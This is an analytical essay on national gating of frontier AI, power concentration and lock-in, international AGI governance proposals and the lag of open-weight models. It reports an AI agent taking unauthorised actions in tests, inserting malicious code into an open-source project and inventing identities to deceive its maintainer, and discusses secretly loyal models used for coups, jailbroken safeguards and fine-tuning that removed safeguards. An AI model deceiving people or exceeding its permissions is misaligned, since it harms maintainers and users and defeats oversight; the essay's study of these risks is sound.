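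An AI model that is secretly loyal to one person could pass that loyalty on to later models. The head of an AI company might replace its researchers with AI systems that obey only the head, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help build the same loyalty into its successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy robots or drones that run on one of them. A coup would not require control of the whole military, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other units could not intervene.

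Detecting a hidden loyalty may require access to a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. If one project's AI were far ahead of everyone else's, outside auditors might also lack the tools to detect hidden loyalties in it.

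Exclusive access to powerful AI would make a coup easier even before the military or the government used it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI, if the AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain. A few executives or officials might keep the strongest version to themselves, citing security. They could use it to find legal loopholes, plan a political campaign or develop weapons without employing anyone who might report them.

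The gap between insiders and outsiders could widen quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce as much AI progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research as three years would at recent rates. At that speed, the 30 days of early access that the government can receive under Executive Order 14409 would cover about nine months of progress at recent rates.

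A rule based on nationality does not by itself give anyone exclusive access, and rival companies, Congress and the courts could still act against a coup plot. Davidson and colleagues also consider the risk of a coup serious when several companies have similar models, so that risk would remain without a gate. Wider access would also increase the risk of misuse. The argument is much stronger against secret lists of approved customers, or models that only a few officials may use, than against a rule that only excludes foreigners.

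Excluding foreigners still removes one possible check. Davidson and colleagues suggest spreading frontier development and the AI chip supply chain across several countries, so that no single government or company makes all the decisions. They would withhold military capabilities from the public but never leave them with one actor. A foreign government with comparable AI might detect a coup in the leading country, or at least protect itself from the new rulers. If the coup succeeded, the plotters would entrench their own values, which might be very different from those in the country's constitution.

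### Fewer outsiders who can find faults

Foreign evaluators had considerable access to American models before 2026. Anthropic gave Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, access to its systems "at various stages of model development" (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that government researchers also saw non-public versions and internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings. Before Fable's launch, American, British and private testers worked with Anthropic's teams for thousands of hours in total to look for ways around its safeguards (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

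This access became less certain after the June order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, though it gave access to similar US organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Nobody has confirmed the reason. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

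By 25 September, Anthropic had withheld a second model from the UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The White House now wanted a US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI could test them, on the grounds that the companies were American (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House had reversed its position by 11 October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). AISI had never had a right to this access. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes the access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, British officials suspect, of the US government.

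A few weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, outside testers at AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. A person rejected it, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, but AISI could not check the new model before its release.

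The same episode supports tighter controls on testing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and connected it to the internet, so the test exposed outsiders to some risk. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and strengthened its containment. American evaluators could also do much of this work. If they were as capable and independent as their foreign colleagues, the loss of British testing would matter less.

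RUSI's research suggests that outside testers will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. Some independent evaluators have also moved closer to national security agencies. If only agencies and companies from one country can examine a model, they may overlook faults that mainly harm people elsewhere, such as a tendency to favour that country's side in a dispute. Missing these faults would make it easier for a hidden loyalty or one-sided values to persist long enough to influence later models, though it would not entrench anything by itself.

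### A gate that AI helps to enforce

A gate would entrench little if it failed within a few years, and restrictions on technology often weaken as the technology becomes cheaper. Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* explains why AI might be an exception. Frontier AI depends on chips and large data centres, which a state can find, and the state can use its own AI to control everyone else's. By contrast, no ruler could stop others from printing pamphlets by printing more of them, and governments failed to contain strong encryption in the Crypto Wars.

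Leicht describes how a government could use its AI to keep its lead. The AI could watch for developers who were catching up, monitor how people made and used advanced chips, and speed up the government's own research so that the gap widened. Leicht concludes that anyone who believes in truly powerful AI must accept that "lockdown can be stable".

Leicht thinks this can happen without officials planning it. After each alarming incident, part of the government imposes a harsh restriction, critics force it to retreat, and a milder restriction stays in place. Companies go along because they fear something worse or because their own models frighten them. They also need the government's support, and the government needs them for strategic advantage and the stock market. The June episode fits this account. Commerce withdrew its order but kept its interpretation of export law, and Anthropic promised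 officials earlier access to some models.

Secrecy could make this entrenchment harder to reverse. Once information about models is classified, intelligence agencies can say that only they understand the risks, and outsiders cannot learn enough to challenge them. The NSA's role and the classified test in Executive Order 14409 are steps in this direction. This would entrench parts of the American state, as intelligence agencies gained influence over civilian ones and the president gained influence over Congress. Many Americans would lose influence along with foreigners.

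The government has also retreated several times, withdrawing the AI Diffusion Framework, the June order and, reportedly, its objection to British testing. Leicht can point to something that remained after most of these reversals, but almost any policy leaves some trace. A better test would be whether total restriction keeps growing over several years. Leicht also observes that many officials do not want to manage AI and would welcome a reason to leave it to others.

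Enforcement abroad would be much harder. The US government can inspect data centres in Virginia but not in Inner Mongolia, and it cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. An American lockdown could therefore last at home while the rest of the world used Chinese models. It would hold worldwide only if China imposed similar restrictions or the United States could stop Chinese development. The government would also have to trust the AI that enforced the lockdown, which is hard after the Hugging Face incident.

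### From concentrated power to permanent control

Power can be highly concentrated for decades without being permanent. Suppose a gate has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, for example through an election, a court ruling, a theft of model weights or a rival's new model. It then has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years and about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its annual chance of ending would have to be less than 0.07 per cent.

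A gate could last indefinitely if its annual risk of ending keeps falling. If that risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every decade, the gate has about a one in eight chance of never ending. This is the pattern behind MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Stable, loyal AI could reduce the domestic part of the risk, as Finnveden and colleagues argue, but it would not remove the risk from foreign rivals.

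Davidson and colleagues address this gap in a footnote, where they write that coup leaders with complete global dominance could lock in their control, but that outsiders could prevent it if the leaders ruled only one state. The same reasoning applies to an elected government that controls the strongest AI. The argument for lock-in is missing the premise that no outside power can force a change, and it also requires someone inside who wants to make the arrangement permanent.

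An economic lead might not be enough to give one country lasting dominance. Even if the United States produced 90 per cent of the world's output, Forethought expects that its growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology and other countries would catch up. The United States could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep an enormous advantage even after everyone had the same technology. If it could claim only a share in proportion to its economy, doing so would only preserve dominance it already had.

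Lock-in might also happen without a single dominant power. Davidson and colleagues mention that states could agree not to interfere with one another and make that agreement permanent. The United States and China could then each control AI at home, and neither would help the other's citizens change their government. With such a treaty, the argument for lock-in would no longer need one country to be dominant, but each side would have to be sure that the other could not break the treaty.

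Gating helps make a country's values and institutions permanent mainly by weakening the outsiders who could otherwise force a change. An 18-day restriction on two commercial models barely weakened outsiders. If one country denied everyone else both chips and models for ten years, and AI automated research and industry during that time, outsiders might lose the means to resist.

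## The case for shared control, or for open access with stronger defences

Supporters of joint control would give some of the countries outside a national gate a formal say over frontier AI. Supporters of resilience expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do, and would use the time before then to make power grids, hospitals and public health systems harder to harm. Both groups reject the idea that the only options are one national gate or no gate.

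### Four institutions that depend on chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from the physical needs of frontier training. If past trends continue, the data centre for the largest training run of 2030 will need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Only a few companies, all in the United States and allied countries, can make the chips and the machines that produce them. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would use this bottleneck to support four institutions:

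- National regulators would require notice of any training run above about 10²⁶ operations. Later they might also have to approve the run and the model's release.
- An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and help share the benefits. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has a similar rule for nuclear material.
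- The US government, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models together in a US-led partnership.

The chips agreement makes the other institutions' rules enforceable. New chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state cannot escape the rules for long by stockpiling. Belfield admits that the agreement would divide the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia could resent it. China would probably be outside the agency, but unlike current export controls, the agreement would let it regain access to chips through verified compliance.

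Allies would have no votes in the partnership. Belfield considers several voting systems but expects the US government to reject any that could cause deadlock or let it be outvoted. It would therefore make decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. It would get first access to the most advanced capabilities, as it does in the F-35 fighter programme, where partner countries share the costs. Users in member countries could reach the models over the internet, or licensed organisations there could hold the weights under inspection. The main computers would be in the United States, under American guard.

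The allies could protect themselves by leaving with their chips, researchers and cheap electricity, and might even build a rival project. Belfield doubts that this threat would be fully credible, because East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China. Nothing in the design stops the United States from leaving or ignoring its partners, apart from the need to replace what they supply. This also weakens Belfield's argument that the partnership would reduce rivals' fear of a surprise attack because a leader would have to win over several governments in secret. A government that makes the decisions and hosts the computers might not need its partners' agreement.

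### An AGI project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a case where allies did have votes. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own a global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and a shared system served that purpose better.

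Votes depended on expected use of the network, so the United States began with 60.1 per cent. For important decisions it needed another 12.5 percentage points, which required some European votes. On some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could only delay those decisions. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

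These terms were temporary. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, members capped the US share at 40 per cent and began moving management from an American company to Intelsat itself. The United States thus gave up its majority on schedule. But everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink, and it accepted less influence later in return for control over the early decisions. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make this trade over AGI if it expects its lead to grow.

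Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this history into a draft treaty. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Voting power would follow ownership:

| Holder | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
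| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project can provide most of its benefits if other countries influence only a few decisions, including when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what limits to place on the values that developers give it. The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but these decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

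The voting rule may constrain the United States less than it seems to. The founders together hold 67 per cent of the shares, so if every share counted and no other country supported a decision, the United States would need all eight of the other founders to reach two-thirds. But companies may buy shares without getting votes. If companies bought the entire 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The founders' separate consent would then be the only check, and the draft treaty leaves it out, although the summary of the proposal includes it. The United States could also block any major decision, including a change to the treaty.

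Member countries would share the profits and could buy advanced chips, but they would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Non-members that gave up frontier training would count as in good standing and would receive cheap, restricted hosted access, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose all AI-related trade. This would be a much stricter gate than the June order for a country that insisted on training its own frontier models.

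### What would keep the leading state from leaving

Forethought's plan relies on physical safeguards against an American takeover of the project. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

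These safeguards give allies more than the right to be consulted, but they might fail when they are most needed. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run a model, so the host country might copy the weights while the model is running. A kill switch works only if the partners notice the takeover in time and the host has not disabled the switch. The allies' control over the chip supply also gives them less leverage once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. Forethought's 2025 paper left open whether any mechanism could enforce the members' commitments after one of them had gained a decisive advantage.

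*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on property law instead of a new treaty organisation. People, companies and governments around the world could buy shares in the firms developing AGI, and some classes of share would carry more votes than others. The host government would promise not to nationalise the firms. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments might seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promise.

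Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be less unequal than a US government project. On the Gini scale, 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is still extremely unequal, and he accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Shares would not guarantee access either, because the host government could still block sales. For example, a foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else.

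### Whether a club of allies avoids lock-in

Bostrom also objects that many international organisations are slow and may be unable to run a competitive AGI project. None runs a frontier project today. Forethought can answer that Intelsat had a signed agreement only two years after the American law behind it, and global coverage five years after that. The negotiations were quick because there were few parties, the Europeans bargained as a bloc, and everyone put off the hardest questions. But the United States avoided the United Nations, partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. Leaving out most of the world made the negotiations faster, but doing the same in an AGI project would give its founders more power to entrench themselves.

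Forethought itself calls the proposed list of founders unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, and says the plan would let the United States entrench its dominance through a monopoly it largely controls. Forethought defends the plan on the grounds that the likely alternative is American control with no partners to resist a would-be dictator. It adds that even a project run by every country would not represent most of the beings whose interests matter, since these include future people, animals and perhaps digital minds.

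That last argument reduces the advantage of a worldwide project over a club, but it gives no reason to expect the club to share power later. All nine founders are rich democracies with close security ties to Washington. They could protect the world from the values of one president or one company, but they would be much less likely to question values they all share. Other countries would mainly gain a share of the project's benefits.

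The treaty's best protection against lock-in is its time limit. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the draft has no provision for what would happen if they failed, and a country that benefited from the temporary rules could wait. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables also helped to end Intelsat's dominance, taking much of its business before its members privatised it in 2001. The AGI treaty, by contrast, would forbid members to build competing frontier models, and the loss of trade would discourage other countries from trying.

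Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, proposes shared access without a single joint project. Countries would sign agreements to share AI technology by default, and a government that wanted to withhold something would have to justify it on security grounds. Partners that accepted more transparency and inspections would get more advanced capabilities. In June, such a rule would have required the US government to explain why a British bank was a security risk. It would also require the country producing the technology to give up some control, which Frazier recognises as the main obstacle.

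### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Shared control still depends on keeping dangerous AI away from everyone outside the arrangement. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper urges governments to also reduce the harm a given capability would do once it has spread.

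In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar argument against the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous models from terrorists. She agrees that terrorists will attempt attacks and that a single one could be catastrophic, but argues that monitoring the frontier and denying everyone a dangerous ability need different policies. Training the best model in the world costs more every year, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres. But the cost of matching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox, falls every year. To keep that ability from everyone, a government must watch ever more people with ever smaller machines.

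Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become both more intrusive and less effective.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of using a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The estimate covers only the use of trained models, so it does not show that training became cheaper at the same rate.

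Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help power and water companies improve their security, to build new defensive tools with the best models, and to plan for recovery after a large attack. To protect against disease, they could stockpile protective equipment, improve monitoring and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. If a hacking capability spread nine months after it first appeared, but hospitals needed 18 months to secure their systems, they would be exposed for nine months. Delaying the spread by three months would reduce this to six, while halving the time hospitals needed would remove the gap.

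Toner therefore supports short delays, and sees value in developers keeping new models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. But she objects to denying access indefinitely, and suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two. She also accepts that chip controls can limit who trains frontier models.

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, applied similar reasoning to the June order while it was still in force. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. At that pace, open models would match Mythos Preview, announced in April, between October 2026 and January 2027, and defenders would have until then to prepare. Mythos could find software flaws faster than the existing system could repair them.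 Yet the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency.

The Stimson Center also warns that restrictions give a few companies and agencies power over what everyone else can learn. When Fable's safeguards flagged a request, an older model answered instead. Users saw a notice of the switch, except when the system detected possible distillation. AI researchers protested that the hidden switches misled them, and Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible too on 11 June. Stimson grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so it objects to restriction as a lasting policy.

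The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, explains why governments often choose restriction over resilience. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to work together for years, whereas the executive branch can restrict a company alone. The paper calls an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order did all three. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a government determined to stop the spread of frontier AI would then restrict open-weight models, require approval for every release and perhaps limit where researchers may travel.

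### Where attack is much cheaper than defence

Resilience may fail if an attacker needs far less time and money than the defenders. In cybersecurity, history partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because they had deeper access to their own systems. But for a time on the early internet, 15-year-olds could shut down leading online shops, and schools and small government offices are still poorly defended.

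Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because developers can send out a software fix over the internet, whereas a new vaccine needs testing and factories. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker with a recipe must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical skills that are difficult to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

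This is a good answer as long as those later steps remain difficult. It also relies on restricting access, since DNA companies must refuse suspicious orders, so the disagreement is partly about where to apply the restriction. Screening DNA orders burdens far fewer people than restricting a general-purpose model, but it fails if attackers can make DNA themselves or buy it from a company that does not screen orders.

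Toner acknowledges the limits of this approach. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. She would not be optimistic if several such threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval. She also excludes from her argument the danger that AI systems escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are. Resilience would not end a leading state's advantage either. Secure computers make a hospital safer from criminals, but its country may still have no AI comparable to the leader's.

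### Open weights on governed chips

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes combining open access with joint control. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for AI in them. For most other countries, downloading an open-weight model and running a small version locally is one of the few ways to use AI without depending on a foreign provider. Gomes argues that if governments restrict such models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers beyond the reach of regulators.

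The evidence for this shift is suggestive. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase total risk, because nobody knows how much misuse the restrictions prevented.

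Gomes also points out that keeping weights private does not fully protect a model's safeguards. Researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through the company's service, for less than $0.20. But the company can still cut off a customer who does this.

Gomes would therefore leave the weights open and put controls on the chips, starting with three rules:

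- Chips would create a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved chips, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules, and would lose some of their abilities if they missed a report.

An international body similar to the IAEA would oversee the system. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could slow down or disable a chip, and a tamper-evident log would record each action. The rules would expire unless members renewed them, and civil society groups would have formal seats and could challenge decisions. These safeguards would do more than the proposed AGI treaty to prevent temporary powers from becoming permanent.

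The technology is not ready. Older chips without these controls would stay in use for years, and many small models already run on ordinary laptops. Most of today's protected computing environments use general-purpose processors, which in one test ran models about 12 times slower than AI chips. Gomes also acknowledges that a government could use the controls to suppress research or favour certain companies. Even close allies might hesitate to buy chips that foreigners could switch off, and after June 2026 they would have a recent example to support their caution.

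## How long a lead lasts when others are denied access

A gate that holds for decades could prevent misuse, but it could also entrench whoever has access. Evidence that gates work therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against them. A gate that fails within a few months cannot prevent misuse for long and is normally too brief to entrench anyone, so someone who expects rivals to catch up soon should expect less benefit and less risk from it. Even a short delay can help, because hospitals and water companies can make good use of six months. Entrenchment would normally take years, unless AI sped up research enough to fit years of progress into a few months.

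The best available evidence of how long a lead lasts is the lag of open-weight models, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and the release of weights that match it. Once such weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can have that level of ability, even if access to the closed model is restricted.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company released the model's weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that each give a model a recent flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, to exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the most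 serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also ran the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Previously, only four publicly released closed models had completed it.

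These results have several limits. The scores may overstate the practical gap for a criminal, because the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers also planted a route in the network, gave the models their first foothold and included no active defenders. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. Scores also vary with the set-up. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had given GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent on the same benchmark. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

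The next strong open model arrived within weeks. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of security work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The security firm Irregular later had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still trailed the leading models.

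Sources disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 was. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after the company announced it. They also bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic benefits from both findings because it sells a competing product and had argued for limiting Mythos. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

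### Estimates of the lag

Wider comparisons give similar figures. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well, then compared release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second figure less because there were fewer networks than tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune its tests to them. It also warns that open models may not match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

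CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate, and found that open models lag by about 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average of about four months.

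The newest estimate is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured on release day is therefore a minimum, since the lag grows each day until a better open model is released.

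Raschka's figures also allow a rough estimate of how long the June order could have kept foreigners from a given level of ability. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Less than five months later, in early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable's score on this index, and people anywhere could download a model with at least Fable's general ability. On 1 December, the weights of Amazon's Ergo, which matches Fable's score, became public, so people could also get such a model from an American company.

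It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero on the same day that Raschka measured it at 93 days. Dborin did not take the prediction seriously, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's release-day figures show no steady decline either: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's measurements show a decline, but only for hacking.

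### What a lag in months leaves out

Old tests can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models on one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leaders score close to 100 per cent, a follower can match them on the test while still being less capable. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 illustrate this. On a public mathematics competition, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent.

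The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. When frontier cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, by AISI's estimate, a leader six months ahead was 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as capable as its follower. Now that they double every four months, a leader six months ahead is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable.

Finally, these comparisons measure a lead from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that companies may reach a score earlier with private models. If a developer kept its best system to itself for six months, these comparisons would miss that part of its lead, and only people inside the gate could use the system.

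### Whether followers depend on copying

If followers stay close mainly through distillation, then restricting hosted access would lengthen the lead. Public evidence that they do is limited. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The accusation does not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation, and it comes from a government that was restricting access to those models.

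Kimi K3's results fit the accusation but do not prove it. Developers of closed models try to block requests for working attacks, so a copier would find few examples to learn from, and attacks are where Kimi K3 was weakest. But it would also have been weakest there if Moonshot had done less training on hacking. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2, mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). If that is true, Z.ai went from one model to the next in about two months without an expensive new base model, though it would be unlikely to disclose that it had copied a competitor.

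Mythos Preview offers a partial test, because only selected organisations could use it and outsiders had few outputs to copy. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, Z.ai caught up in about five months anyway. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was publicly available and scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks, so any copier shut out of Mythos Preview could have used GPT-5.5 instead. A limit on one company's model is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a state closed off all of them.

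### Chips spread more slowly than models

The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's newest chip has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Chinese substitutes will probably not arrive before 2030.

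Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. They counted cooling units on satellite images of the Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to work out how much power it could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and even the top of the range would be only about an eighth. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

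The difference is much smaller across whole countries than at a single site. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 gigawatts in the United States, though they note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Comparing gigawatts overstates China's computing power, because Huawei's chips do less work with the same electricity. Counting only Huawei's production understates it, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

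A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models, because training one excellent model takes only part of its computing power and good methods spread quickly. The number of chips matters more for how many copies of the model can run at once. If two countries had equally good models but one could run ten times as many AI researchers or factory controllers, that country would have a large advantage. The argument that a leading economy could outgrow the rest of the world depends on this capacity to run many copies.

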